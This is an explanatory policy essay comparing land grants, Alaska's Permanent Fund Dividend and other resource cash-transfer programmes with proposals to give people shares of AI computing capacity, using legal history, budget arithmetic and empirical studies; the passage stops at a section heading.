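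Discrimination limited what Black families could do with their wealth, but the wealth was still useful. Creek Freedmen gained from oil in a state with segregated schools and serious racial violence. But a literate son could not easily turn his education into a good job if employers would not hire him. Both the Cherokee and Creek studies compare Black people with other Black people, or one racial gap with another, so they show that assets can help people who face discrimination, but not that assets can make up for it.

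### How long land stayed evenly divided

Supporters of the Homestead Act also hoped it would keep land from concentrating in a few hands. In *Does Equality Persist*, Leonard and Kogelmann (2022) found that the Act made land ownership more equal at first, but that the effect disappeared within 100 years.

*Does Equality Persist* uses the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and close to 1 if one person has nearly everything. Estimates in its appendix compare counties with similar soil, climate, terrain and railroads. If homesteads made up an extra 10 percentage points of a county's private land patents, the Gini coefficient for the size of those patents was about 3.4 percent lower in 1935. That is partly true by definition, because most homesteaders received the same 160 acres.

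The sizes of working farms are a better guide to what happened after people could buy and sell land. The same increase in homesteading lowered the 1935 coefficient for farm sizes by only 0.6 percent, from an average of 0.344 to about 0.342. In 1900, among counties near the edge of settlement in 1860, the reduction was about 1 to 2 percent in most comparisons. So even the early gain in equality was small when measured by farms rather than patents, although farm sizes measure ownership imperfectly where many farmers rent their land.

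Even where inequality returned, some of the original families may have done well by selling their land at a good price. A voluntary sale and a foreclosure can increase the concentration of land ownership by the same amount, so researchers have to track the families as well as the land to tell which happened.

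## Resource dividends in Alaska and elsewhere

Alaska keeps its residents' shared oil wealth in a fund and pays them part of the income each year. They can't sell that wealth, whereas a homestead family could sell its farm and leave its grandchildren only what remained of the money. Newborn Alaskans also qualify for their own dividends, unlike most people born too late to enroll in an Alaska Native corporation. But the dividend has been much less secure than the fund. In 2026 the fund was worth $91.9 billion, while each resident's $1,200 dividend bought little more than a third of what the first dividend, $1,000, bought in 1982.

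### How money moves through the Permanent Fund

In 1969 oil companies paid Alaska $900 million for the right to drill on its North Slope, where they had found oil at Prudhoe Bay the year before. That was more than the state budget, according to *From Oil Wells to Citizens' Wealth* (Kaznacheev, 2026), a working paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. The state soon spent the money. *Permanent Fund Has Been Permanent for 50 Years* (Persily, 2026) quotes a legislator who wrote in 1975 that people all over Alaska were asking what had happened to it. In 1976 Alaskans voted by about two to one to create the Permanent Fund.

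The fund has two accounts. The principal holds the state's deposits, and the constitution forbids the legislature to spend it. The earnings reserve receives the fund's realized income, such as interest, rent and profits from selling shares. The legislature can spend the reserve with a simple majority vote.

Mineral royalties added $535 million to the Alaska Permanent Fund's principal in fiscal year 2026, which ended on June 30, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board Approves Audited FY26 Financials and Advances FY28 Budget Proposal* (2026). The fund's realized income was $8.2 billion, about 15 times as much, so the dividend now depends far more on financial markets than on the current price of oil.

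Since 2018, state law has limited how much the legislature should take from the reserve each year:

yearly draw = 5 percent × average value of the fund at the end of five earlier fiscal years

For fiscal year 2027, the five years are 2021 to 2025. The average was about $79.9 billion, so the draw is

0.05 × $79.9 billion = $4.0 billion

The formula skips the most recent year, so legislators know the amount well before they write the budget. Averaging also softens the effect of a crash. If the fund lost 20 percent in one year and stayed there, the first draw to include that year would be only about 4 percent smaller. The draw goes into the state's general fund, and the legislature divides it between dividends and government services.

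A 5 percent draw will exceed the fund's real earnings if returns fall even slightly short of projections. In *Follow Up on the LB&A Committee Meeting on March 4, 2025*, a letter to legislators, the corporation's chief executive projects that the fund will earn about 5.15 percent a year above inflation (Mitchell 2025). One senator has proposed reducing the draw to 4.5 percent.

The limit on the draw is also an ordinary law, which the legislature can change or override. Because the legislature can't spend the principal, the reserve could run out of spendable money while the fund was still worth tens of billions of dollars. The fund's trustees want to merge the two accounts and put the limit in the constitution, as *The Impact of Constitutionalizing the POMV and Capping the Draw* explains. Legislators introduced 15 bills related to the fund in their 2026 session, but none passed, according to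 the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board of Trustees Regular Meeting Packet* (2026).

Even the principal's protection against inflation depends on a yearly vote. State law calls for the legislature to move enough money from the reserve to the principal to offset inflation. The legislature moved nothing in 2025 or 2026, though the formula called for about $3.3 billion over the two years, according to the Alaska Permanent Fund Corporation's *APFC Board of Trustees Ethics Audit Cybersecurity Committee Meeting Packet* (2026). Earlier legislatures sometimes moved more than the formula required, but the shortfall since 2016 still comes to $4.6 billion.

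### The statutory dividend for 2026

State law also contains a formula for the dividend, which the legislature no longer follows. As reproduced by FindLaw, the statute makes 21 percent of the fund's net income over the last five fiscal years available for distribution. Half of that is meant for dividends. In simplified form,

statutory dividend = (0.5 × 0.21 × five years' net income − program costs) ÷ number of recipients

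The first three figures below come from Mitchell's letter and the last two from the corporation's 2026 accounts. They leave out gains on assets the fund has not sold.

| Fiscal year | Net income, $ million |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 4,544 |
| 2023 | 2,491 |
| 2024 | 4,195 |
| 2025 | 5,866 |
| 2026 | 8,190 |
| Total | 25,286 |

The amount for dividends is therefore

0.5 × 0.21 × $25,286 million = $2,655 million

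The number of recipients is less certain. Estimates reported by the Juneau Independent put the total cost of a $1,000 dividend at $674 million and a $1,500 dividend at $992 million. The extra $500 per person costs $318 million, which implies 636,000 recipients. At $1,000 each, they would receive $636 million, leaving about $38 million for administration and other costs. The statutory dividend would then be

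($2,655 million − $38 million) ÷ 636,000 = about $4,100

If only 600,000 people qualified, it would be about $4,400.

Brad Keithley, who campaigns for larger dividends, gives a figure of roughly $3,900 in *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026). The state's accounts suggest this is slightly too low. The governor's January budget proposal was lower still, at $2,366 million, or about $3,650 each. The formula implies that the proposal assumed the fund would realize about $5.4 billion in fiscal 2026, but it realized $8.2 billion. Keithley may also have used a forecast that predated the final accounts.

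A full dividend would have taken about two-thirds of the $4.0 billion draw. In 2018 the legislature limited how much the state can draw from the fund, but it left in place the old dividend formula, which allots most of the draw to residents.

### The first scheme and *Zobel v. Williams*

Under the legislature's first plan, passed in 1980, each adult would receive at least $50 for every year they had lived in Alaska since it became a state in 1959. At that minimum rate, someone who had lived there for all 21 years would receive $1,050, while someone who had lived there for one year would receive $50.

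Ronald and Patricia Zobel, lawyers who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued, arguing that the plan violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. The state argued that the plan would encourage people to settle and stay in Alaska, give them a reason to want the fund managed carefully, and reward them for past contributions to the state.

Alaska's Supreme Court sided with the state. As Lester (2025) explains in *The (Im)permanent Fund Dividend*, the court saw little penalty for newcomers, because they gained money by moving to Alaska even if others gained more. Newcomers who stayed could also eventually build up the same years of credit.

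The US Supreme Court reversed the decision in 1982 by eight votes to one. The first two justifications did not support counting years of residence before the program existed. A payment announced in 1980 could not affect whether people had lived in Alaska in 1965. The Court rejected the third altogether, because a state that could divide benefits according to past contributions might also give long-standing residents better access to schools, parks or police protection.

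Alaska switched to equal payments and sent out the first $1,000 dividends that year. It can still require applicants to prove that they live there, and they generally must have been residents for the whole previous calendar year. But it can't base established residents' payments on how long ago they arrived. The first plan would have limited how much newcomers reduced everyone else's share. With equal payments and a fixed budget, a 10 percent increase in recipients lowers each person's dividend by about 9 percent.

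### Claiming a dividend and claiming land

Alaskans apply for a dividend by filling in a form, whereas homesteaders had to move, build a house and farm for five years. Parents can apply for their children, and permanent residents can qualify without being US citizens. The Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) set October 1 as the first payment date for approved applicants who had filed online and chosen direct deposit. People who used a paper form or wanted a check had to wait until October 22.

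About 80 percent of Alaska's roughly 740,000 residents received the 2026 dividend. Uptake among eligible people must be higher, because the population includes recent arrivals and others who don't qualify. In Russia, only about one citizen in 900 took a Far Eastern hectare in the program's first ten years. The hectare was a larger asset for people who could use it, but claiming money is much easier than building on remote land.

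Alaskans have to apply every year, however, and those who miss the deadline can lose that year's dividend. The state also has to verify eligibility each time, whereas a land office could close a homesteader's file after issuing the land patent.

Some Alaska residents are ineligible for the dividend because of criminal convictions. Since September 2026, people whose convictions were later overturned have been able to ask the state to review the dividends they missed. Although the program is nearly universal, someone can still lose a payment because of a mistake in conviction records.

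### Employment and poverty

A yearly payment could lead people to work less, since they can afford the same things on fewer hours of work. It could also create jobs if they spend the money at local shops and restaurants. Jones and Marinescu (2022) studied the combined effect in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*.

To estimate what would have happened in Alaska without dividends, the researchers used a method called synthetic control. They found a weighted mix of other states that resembled Alaska before the first dividend and followed it through 2014. They then repeated the exercise on states that had never paid a dividend to see how often chance alone might produce a similar result.

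Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no effect of Alaska's dividend on the share of people with jobs. The share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent. Employment held up better in businesses that serve local customers than in those that sell mainly outside the state. This fits the idea that spending from the dividend created jobs and offset any tendency to work less.

Other states may not be a good comparison for Alaska, whose economy was changing for other reasons just before the dividend began. Alaska finished its oil pipeline in 1977 and repealed its income tax in 1980. The dividend was also far too small to live on, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to $20,000 a year. Bibler, Guettabi and Reimer studied shorter-term responses to dividends of different sizes and found that women reduced their working hours somewhat.

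Watson, Guettabi and Reimer used Anchorage police records to look for harm in the weeks after payment. They found that incidents involving drugs or alcohol rose 14 percent on the day after the dividend arrived and 10 percent over four weeks. Property crime fell 8 percent. The changes were small when spread over a full year.

The evidence on poverty is more direct, because a dividend is itself income. Berman and Reamey, whose 2016 study Kaznacheev cites, estimate that dividends have kept 15,000 to 25,000 Alaskans, or 2 to 3 percent of the population, above the poverty line. They calculated who would fall below the line if the dividend disappeared and their family's other income stayed the same.

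Suppose a family of four earns $30,000 and the poverty line for a family that size is $33,000. A dividend of $1,000 per person raises its income to $34,000, so it no longer counts as poor. If the family earned $25,000, the same $4,000 would not change the poverty rate, though it might matter more to the family. The estimate would be too high if the dividend led people to work less, but Jones and Marinescu's results give little reason to expect a large error.

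Berman later studied Alaska Natives in rural areas, where jobs are scarce. Official surveys recorded dividend income poorly, so he reconstructed family incomes from household data. The dividend reduced poverty substantially, especially among children and older people, but its effect shrank over time.

### Casino dividends and Cherokee children

The strongest evidence on children comes from North Carolina rather than Alaska. The Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians began sharing casino profits with its members in 1996. Every adult received the same amount, about $4,000 a year on average in the period studied. The tribe held each child's share in trust until adulthood.

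By luck, researchers had been following 1,420 children in the area since 1993, including about 350 Native children. Akee, Copeland and colleagues (2010) used their records in *Parents' Incomes and Children's Outcomes*. The children were 9, 11 or 13 when the study began, so the youngest spent more of their childhood in a home that received the payments. But younger children might have done better anyway, for example because local schools were improving. Akee and colleagues therefore compared the age groups among both Cherokee and non-Native children:

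effect = (younger − older Cherokee children) − (younger − older non-Native children)

For children from the poorest households, an extra $4,000 a year led to about one more year of education by age 21. It also reduced the chance of committing a minor crime at ages 16 and 17 by 22 percent. Parents did not work less, and their relationships with their children improved. Akee and colleagues consider these better relationships a likely reason for the children's gains.

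Part of the effect on schooling may have come from the trust. Young people who finished high school could collect their savings at 18, while others had to wait until 21. The youngest group had more money waiting for them, and so more reason to graduate. This incentive would not explain the improvement in parenting. In a later paper, Akee and colleagues also found better emotional health and behavior among adolescents, especially those who started with the most difficulties.

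The children of Georgia's land lottery winners showed no such gains. The Cherokee children may have done better because the payments continued every year, because the money did not depend on farming, or because they had high schools to attend. Data on a few hundred children from one tribe cannot show which of these mattered.

The Cherokee payments were much larger than a typical Alaskan adult's dividend, though Alaskan families also receive money for each child. At $1,200 per person, an Alaskan couple with two children gets $4,800. A Cherokee couple got about $8,000 a year in the 1990s, when a dollar bought roughly twice as much.

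### The 2016 veto and the 2017 ruling

From 1983 to 2015 the state paid dividends by formula, and many Alaskans came to think of them as a right. But oil prices collapsed in 2014, and the state faced large deficits. Under the formula, the 2016 dividends would have totaled $1.362 billion, or about $2,052 per person. Governor Bill Walker vetoed nearly half of that amount, reducing the dividend to $1,022.

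Bill Wielechowski, a Democratic state senator, and two former Republican legislators sued. They argued that voters had allowed the state to set the fund's income aside for dividends when they approved the fund in 1976. If so, the legislature did not need to vote each year to appropriate the money, and the governor had nothing to veto.

The Alaska Supreme Court ruled against the plaintiffs in 2017. The state constitution generally prevents the government from reserving revenue for a particular purpose, so that each legislature can decide its own spending. The 1976 amendment made an exception for royalties going into the fund, but the court held that this exception did not cover income from the fund. Dividends therefore needed an appropriation like other state spending, and the governor could reduce it.

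The 1976 ballot summary supports this reading. In Persily's copy, the summary states that the income would go into the general fund "unless otherwise provided by law". It does not mention individual payments, which the legislature created four years later.

Legislators have set the amount through budget negotiations ever since, and it has changed sharply from one year to the next.

| Year | Payment per person | Energy relief included |
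|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $3,284 | About $650 |
| 2023 | $1,312 | None |
| 2024 | $1,702 | $298 |
| 2025 | $1,000 | None |
| 2026 | $1,200 | $200 |

A family of four received $13,136 in dividends in 2022 and $5,248 a year later. Borrowing in the expectation that the larger payment would continue would have been risky for the family. The 2025 dividend was the smallest ever after inflation, KMXT reported in *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025), even though the fund had just reached its highest year-end value.

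Election timing seems to matter too. *Alaska's 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (Juneau Empire, 2025) reported that since 2020 legislators had approved larger payments in election years than in other years. The pattern held in 2026, but only because of the energy payment. Higher oil prices in 2022 and 2026 gave legislators more to spend, so elections may not explain the whole difference.

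Kaznacheev calls the dividend the "third rail" of Alaskan politics, meaning that politicians who touch it risk their careers. That risk may explain why nobody has abolished the dividend, but it hasn't stopped the legislature from paying less than the formula amount in every year since the veto.

### Spending the money on services

The governor's January 2026 budget proposed a full statutory dividend. According to the Alaska Legislature's *UGF Short Fiscal Summary* (2026), this would have raised the cost of dividends from $685 million to $2,366 million and left a deficit of about $1.5 billion. Covering the deficit would have used nearly half of the state's main budget reserve. The House voted for $1,500 per person and the Senate for $1,000, and negotiators agreed on $1,200.

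Supporters of spending more on services can point out that the state's spending on its agencies fell 16.6 percent after inflation between fiscal 2015 and 2026, according to the Legislative Finance Division's *Alaska Budget Update* (2026). A full dividend would cost almost as much as the state's education and health departments combined. At a policy forum described in Commonwealth North's *What's New*, State Senator Cathy Giessel asked Alaskans to think of the dividend as a large government expense rather than just a check.

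Some services are also hard for people to buy individually. Suppose repairing a bridge costs $100 per resident and is worth $150 to each. Everyone gains if the government repairs it, but one person with a $100 dividend can't. Cash is better for needs that vary between families, such as food, heating or car repairs. The best way to divide the money therefore depends partly on whether the government would spend another dollar on something like the bridge or on a wasteful project.

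The case for paying the money out is that when the legislature keeps it, poor families lose a larger share of their income than rich ones. Based on Keithley's figure, the 2026 payment was $2,700 per person below the statutory dividend. For a family of four that is $10,800, equal to 27 percent of a $40,000 income but 2.7 percent of a $400,000 income. Few tax systems would charge a poor family the same amount as a rich one, and charge more for each additional child.

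Cutting dividends also puts more of the cost on Alaskans than most taxes would. Keithley cites estimates by ISER, a research institute at the University of Alaska Anchorage. If the state raises $1 billion by reducing dividends, residents lose about $860 million. The other $140 million is federal income tax they would have paid on the dividends. A seasonal sales tax that raised the same amount would cost residents about $680 million, because visitors would pay much of it.

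*Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response* (Keithley, 2026) adds that the dividend gives ordinary families income from assets, which wealthy families already have. The richest fifth of American households received an average of about $10,200 from investments and property in 2024, compared with $1,300 for the middle fifth. A family of four with a full dividend would receive more than either average.

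These are good arguments against using dividend cuts to raise money, but they do not show that Alaska should spend less on services. The state could pay larger dividends and collect an income or sales tax. Richer residents would then pay back more than their dividend, and poorer ones would keep most of it. Instead, Alaska has no state income tax or general state sales tax, and it relies heavily on dividend cuts whenever the budget is short. Services have lost funding too. Between 2016 and 2026, inflation-adjusted state spending fell by about $1 billion on dividends and $1.6 billion on government operations, according to slides by ISER (2026).

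Norway's oil fund is many times the size of Alaska's, but it sends no checks to individuals. The government uses part of the fund's expected return to help pay for public services. Norwegians therefore receive much of the benefit through schools, hospitals and pensions, and elected politicians decide how to divide it.

### Iran's payments and inflation

Iran replaced cheap energy with cash payments. For years the government had kept fuel prices far below export prices, which encouraged waste and gave the most to people with large houses and several cars. In December 2010 it raised prices sharply and began paying compensation. More than 70 million people became eligible for 455,000 rials each a month, about $45 at the official exchange rate.

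The payment was 28 percent of median household income per person, a large sum for a poor family. In a 2018 study, Salehi-Isfahani and Mostafavi-Dehzooei compared people who had been receiving the money for different lengths of time and found no evidence that it led them to work less. Poverty also fell at first, from about 13 percent of Iranians in 2009 to 8 percent in 2013, measured by the World Bank's $5.50-a-day line. The Bank thought the payments were a likely reason.

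But the government fixed the payment in rials and did not raise it as prices rose. The buying power left after several years is

original payment ÷ (1 + inflation rate) ^ number of years

At 25 percent inflation, a payment that starts at $45 is worth about $23 after three years and $15 after five. Inflation was higher than that in some years, partly because of sanctions and a currency collapse. The payment had lost more than half its value by the end of 2014, and poverty began to rise again.

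The higher fuel prices had not brought in enough money to cover the payments, so raising the payments would have made the deficit worse. Kaznacheev describes the reform as a success without mentioning inflation. The reform did show that a government could quickly start paying almost an entire population. Iranians who looked only at the monthly amount in rials would have seen no cut for years, whereas Alaskans could read about every cut to their dividend in the state budget.

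### Mongolia's payments and the mining bust

During the 2008 election, Mongolia's two main parties competed to promise voters cash from the country's new mines before the country had earned the money. Universal payments began in 2010, and by 2011 every citizen was entitled to 21,000 tögrög a month, or about $17.

Mongolia's government paid people from current mining revenue and borrowed against revenue it expected later, without first building up a large fund. Coal income then fell short of expectations, and in 2012 the government ended the universal payments and went back to a program for children. Yeung and Howes (2015) found in *Resources-to-Cash* that the payments had reduced poverty and inequality but that the country could not afford to continue them.

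Suppose a mine brings in $100 million in a good year and $20 million when prices fall. A government that pays out everything must cut payments by 80 percent in the bad year. If it instead saves the revenue for several years and then pays out 5 percent of the fund's value each year, one bad year will hardly affect the payments. But the first payment from a $100 million fund would be only $5 million, and a party offering that in an election would be competing with one promising the whole $100 million.

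Alaska saves resource revenue in a fund and pays dividends from the fund's income, which protects payments against a drop in that revenue. The dividend still fell, because saving the revenue does not stop a government from using the income for something else.

### Why few places have copied Alaska

Kaznacheev argues that politics and habit, more than technical difficulty, keep governments from paying resource dividends. In many oil states, leaders use the revenue to pay for the army, public jobs and favors to supporters, so they would lose power by sending it directly to citizens. Even honest officials may assume that the government should manage the money or that people would waste it. Kaznacheev answers that most Alaskans report using their dividends for savings, debts and other practical purposes, and that governments waste money too.

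Timing also makes Alaska's dividend hard to copy. Once oil revenue pays for schools and salaries, a new dividend has to take money from people who already depend on it. Alaska voted for its fund in 1976, shortly before oil began to flow through its pipeline. Kaznacheev therefore sees the best opportunities in countries such as Guyana, where large oil revenues are recent, and in new sources of minerals such as lithium. Countries that already have sovereign wealth funds could start by paying out a small part of the returns.

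This explanation works better for dictatorships than for well-run democracies. Norway had the money, the fund and the institutions to pay a dividend, but chose public services instead. The Canadian province of Alberta also set up an oil fund in 1976, but its only universal payment was a check for 400 Canadian dollars in 2006. Voters there may have preferred lower taxes or better services to an annual check.

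Kaznacheev also lists Alaska's high incomes, low inequality and population growth among the signs that its model works. But oil itself could have produced much of this, and federal spending and military bases have also supported the state's economy. The narrower research on employment and poverty is better evidence for the dividend.

Population size also limits the model. Alaska's fund holds about $124,000 per resident, and its yearly draw is about $5,400 per resident before the legislature divides it. Split among all 340 million Americans, the same fund would hold $270 per person and the yearly draw would be about $12. To pay a noticeable dividend, a large country needs either far more resource wealth or another source of income. Kaznacheev rejects AI as that source, arguing that private investment, rather than a shared natural resource, creates most of its value.

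## Granting compute

Some proposals for AI would give people time on the chips that run AI models, rather than first turning a shared resource into cash, as Alaska does. No government has done this for a whole population, so the evidence comes from smaller public programs for researchers and from comparisons with land.

### Proposals and existing programs

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, suggested universal basic compute in a 2024 podcast interview. He had earlier run an experiment that paid more than 3,000 people between $50 and $1,000 a month, but now wondered whether everyone might instead get "a slice of GPT-7's compute", a share of the capacity that runs a future OpenAI model. People could use their slice, resell it or donate it to cancer research. TechSpot noted that he gave no further details. In *Three Observations*, Altman (2025) mentioned a "compute budget" for everyone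 on Earth, but thought that simply making AI cheaper might work as well. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that he told The Atlantic in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough, and that he favored universal basic compute or public wealth funds. None of these statements specifies how much compute each person would get, for how long, or who would pay for it.

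The "compute commons" in Girishankar's AI Homestead plan for CSIS is more specific about who would supply the capacity. Companies that want major federal permits or support for their data centers would have to contribute some capacity to local pools. Nearby entrepreneurs, schools and community colleges could then buy time at below-market rates. Girishankar compares this to older duties on infrastructure companies, such as railroads' duty to carry mail at regulated rates. The proposal leaves open how much capacity companies would owe, how large the discount would be and how long the duty would last.

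The National Science Foundation (NSF) already grants computing time and other AI resources through the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which it launched in January 2024 as a two-year pilot. Researchers and educators at American universities, nonprofits, public agencies and startups can apply with a project, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. Successful applicants receive computing time, models or other resources for 12 months. About 900 teams and educators took part in the first two and a half years (Bruch, 2026, *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*). In September 2026 NSF awarded $35 million over five years for a center to run the program, a move it describes as a step from a pilot to long-term infrastructure. A separate $100 million program will initially support ten regional hubs (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI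 Research Infrastructure*).

California's version, CalCompute, has not got as far. Legislators first included it in a 2024 AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed after OpenAI lobbied against it, according to Tech Policy Press. A 2025 law revived the idea, but the state left it out of its 2026 budget. An independent group then set up the planning consortium itself, and its report is due by January 1, 2027, according to StateScoop's *California researchers are mapping public AI resources to help communities keep pace* (2026). In November 2026 a state agency recommended building a publicly owned facility for researchers, funded by a surcharge on the fees that AI developers pay to outside verification organizations. Some Californian colleges are meanwhile setting up their own data centers, according to Echelman's *Why California's universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026).

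The European Union has spent more. *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI* (Nagar and Eaves, 2025) puts the budget of its public supercomputer network at about €7 billion for 2021 to 2027. Researchers can apply for free time on the network, and so can companies that agree to publish their results. A newer scheme, AI Factories, adds computing hubs that also serve startups and industry. In 2025 the EU planned to launch 15 of these hubs by 2026 and buy nine new supercomputers, which would triple the network's AI capacity.

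The American and European programs choose among applicants according to their projects, so they are closer to research grants than to homesteads. This suits their purpose, because a university captures little of the value of its discoveries, which gives the public a reason to subsidize the work. That argument does not extend to a compute allowance that people use for themselves.

### How compute differs from land

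Land that a homesteader claimed in 1870 can still grow wheat, but few AI chips will be worth running after ten years. Newer chips do more work with the same electricity, so an old chip can become uneconomic while it still works. Nvidia introduced the H100 in 2022 and has since replaced it with faster models. A grant of chips is therefore temporary unless someone keeps buying new ones.

The price of a given result also falls quickly, by about tenfold a year according to Altman's *Three Observations*. He later said, in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, that the cost of getting the same answer to a hard problem had fallen about 1,000-fold between OpenAI's first reasoning model and one released roughly 16 months later. A tenfold yearly drop would give only a 22-fold reduction in that time. Altman chose the most striking case and was unsure of the dates. Even the slower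 rate, though, has no parallel in farmland.

People can use compute without moving. A homesteader had to live on the plot, but someone in Alabama can run a program on chips in Texas or sell the computing time to a company in London. This makes a compute grant much easier to claim than a homestead. It also lets recipients sell on the first day, before they find out what the compute could do.

A large block of compute is often worth more than the same amount split into small pieces, because training an advanced model takes a huge number of chips working on one calculation, with fast connections between them. Voltage Park, a cloud company, gave NAIRR one million hours of time on H100 chips, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). A single team could use that to run 1,000 chips for six weeks, enough to train a small language model, while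 splitting it equally among 340 million Americans would give each person about 11 seconds.

Small shares of compute are easier to recombine than small shares of land if the chips are in one place. Heirs to a Native allotment needed almost everyone's agreement to build on it, but a broker could automatically buy seconds of computing time from a million people and resell them as a block. Chips in a million homes would be far less useful for training, because the connections between them are slow.

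Sources disagree on whether one person's use of compute leaves less for others. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) lists computing capacity among the assets that people can share without depleting them. That is true of software and data but not of chips, because chip time used for one job is unavailable for another. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, is right to treat compute more like a fishery or a pasture, where one person's use reduces what remains. But unlike fish, which can breed if nobody catches them, chip time is lost if nobody uses it.

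### What an equal share would buy

Some lessons from land apply to compute better than others. In the comparisons below, a lesson is strong if the same mechanism should work for compute, weak if much of the mechanism doesn't apply to compute or the evidence from land is doubtful, and untested if no land program tried anything comparable.

Nagar and Eaves estimate that NAIRR provides computing power equal to about 5,000 H100 chips. Divided equally among Americans and running all year, these would give each person

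5,000 × 8,760 hours ÷ 340 million = 0.13 hours, or about 7.7 minutes a year

If an hour on an H100 rents for $2 (an assumed price), each share is worth 26 cents a year.

Now suppose the government never renews the chips. After three years a tenth of them have failed, and the rent for the others has fallen by 30 percent a year. (These rates are invented.) The share is then worth

26 cents × 0.9 × 0.7³ = 8 cents

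But 8 cents may buy more than 26 cents did. If the price of an answer of today's quality kept falling tenfold each year, after three years a dollar would buy 1,000 times as many answers, and 8 cents would buy about 300 times as many as 26 cents did. This would help a person who wants advice on a tax form much more than a person running a business, whose competitors would have cheaper answers too. If private companies doubled their capacity every year while the public stock stayed the same size, each recipient's fraction of the total would fall by seven-eighths over the same three years.

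The government would need about 19 million H100s, valued at the same rent, to give everyone $1,000 worth of compute a year. That would match Alaska's 2026 dividend without the energy payment, but it would take nearly 3,900 times as many chips as NAIRR has. NAIRR can support useful work because it concentrates its capacity on relatively few projects. If it supports around 360 projects a year and divides the chips evenly, each gets the equivalent of 14 chips running nonstop.

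Many homesteads in dry country were too small to support a family. Compute grants could likewise be too small for people who want to train a model or live off the grant. This is less of a concern for everyday use, because even a small amount of compute is useful to someone who only wants a question answered.

### Use conditions and resale

A government could give people compute credits that expire if unused, or credits that they can sell. Suppose each person's credits would sell for $100, and using them is worth $150 to a programmer and $20 to a retiree. If neither can sell, the two together gain $170, and the retiree uses up capacity that someone else would have paid $100 for. If they can sell for $90 after fees, the retiree sells and the two together gain $240.

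Credits that expire also give the supplier a reason to make them hard to use. A company that owes everyone $100 of compute can sell whatever people fail to claim, so it would benefit from a confusing website. The government could avoid this by paying only for credits that people redeem, or by selling unclaimed compute and sharing out the proceeds.

Requiring people to use their credits would be even less effective, because running a script that does pointless calculations overnight would take even less effort than digging the dry furrows that passed for irrigation ditches under the Desert Land Act. The land grants are strong evidence that people fake compliance when it is easy to do so. The findings from Kansas, where homesteading rules may have discouraged people from taking other work, are weak evidence here because using compute does not tie anyone to a farm.

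A ban on resale could still lead someone who would have sold the credits to try an AI tool and find that it helps at work. Nobody has compared recipients who could sell with similar ones who could not, so this benefit is untested.

Letting people save credits for later creates a practical problem, because the supplier cannot store chip time. If students saved their credits all year and redeemed them in the week before exams, the supplier would need many chips that sat idle the rest of the year, or would have to make people wait. Short expiry dates would spread out demand, but they would hurt a small business that needs one large job a year, unless it could trade credits with others.

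How far ahead people can sell their compute allowance matters more than whether they can sell it at all. Someone who sells one year's allowance too cheaply gets another the next year, but someone who sells a lifetime's allowance gets no more. The case against lifetime sales is strong, because many people would probably sell a long-lived claim on compute too cheaply, as Russians did with their privatization vouchers. Letting people sell only the current year's allowance would work like a lease. Mexican farmers benefited from being able to rent out their land, but this only weakly supports annual compute sales, since renting also let those farmers move away for work.

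### Frontier models or leftovers

Time on a chip does not include the right to run any particular model. The leading American companies keep their best models on their own servers, so a person with a general chip allowance would have to use models that anyone can download. Altman's slice of GPT-7 would give access to a leading model, but only the one OpenAI chose to offer.

A company could also meet its obligations with capacity it does not want. The CSIS plan includes no quality standard for the portion of compute to be provided, so a data center could offer its oldest chips, or time at three in the morning, when demand is low. NAIRR relies partly on cloud credits and other resources donated by firms such as Microsoft and Nvidia, so those firms partly determine what researchers can get.

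A company required to give away 10 percent of its chip-hours could give away the least valuable ones. A million ordinary hours that rent for $2 each would cost it $2 million in lost sales, while a million that it could sell for only 20 cents each would cost it $200,000, and the official report would show the same number of hours. Setting the obligation in terms of market value, or letting recipients choose when to use their hours, would largely prevent this.

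The lesson about exclusions applies strongly to compute, because leftover compute could be as disappointing as the land left for freed people in the South. Falling AI prices make leftovers less of a problem for some users, since last year's best model may be good enough to draft a letter. They are a bigger problem for a startup whose competitors have this year's model.

### Who can revoke access

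A homesteader with a land patent could keep the land without anyone's further help, but compute requires someone to supply electricity, replace chips and maintain the software. Permanent ownership of today's chips would be worth little, so a recipient's security depends on whether someone has to renew the grant.

Existing programs offer little security of this kind. NAIRR awards last 12 months, and California dropped CalCompute from its budget before the program had any computers. A company can withdraw a model, change its prices or close an account. A legislature can cut a compute allowance, as Alaska's has cut the dividend, and the cut may be harder to notice if recipients still get the same number of hours on older chips.

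People who own their computers are harder to cut off from compute. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Absolutely Hates the Idea of People Running Their Own AI* that Altman sees no sense in people running models at home. Altman has a commercial interest in the question, since OpenAI sells access to models on its servers. But shared data centers are more efficient, because a home computer sits idle most of the day and cannot hold the largest models.

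Weeks warns in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* that private schemes could leave people dependent on companies. Credits that can be used with only one supplier would do this most directly. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) already offers such credits for outside research on its policy ideas, up to $1 million for OpenAI's own services, along with grants of up to $100,000. A researcher can refuse the offer, but a family that relied on one company's credits for schooling or medical advice would have more to lose by criticizing that company. Vouchers that every supplier had to accept would reduce this risk.

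Albertus's evidence that governments withheld land titles to keep farmers dependent is a weak guide to how companies would behave, because companies, unlike governments, compete for customers and have no police. The finding from Buenos Aires that families with secure titles built better houses is also a weak guide, because a programmer can often move software to another supplier with modest effort, while a family cannot move a house to another plot.

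### Who can turn compute into income

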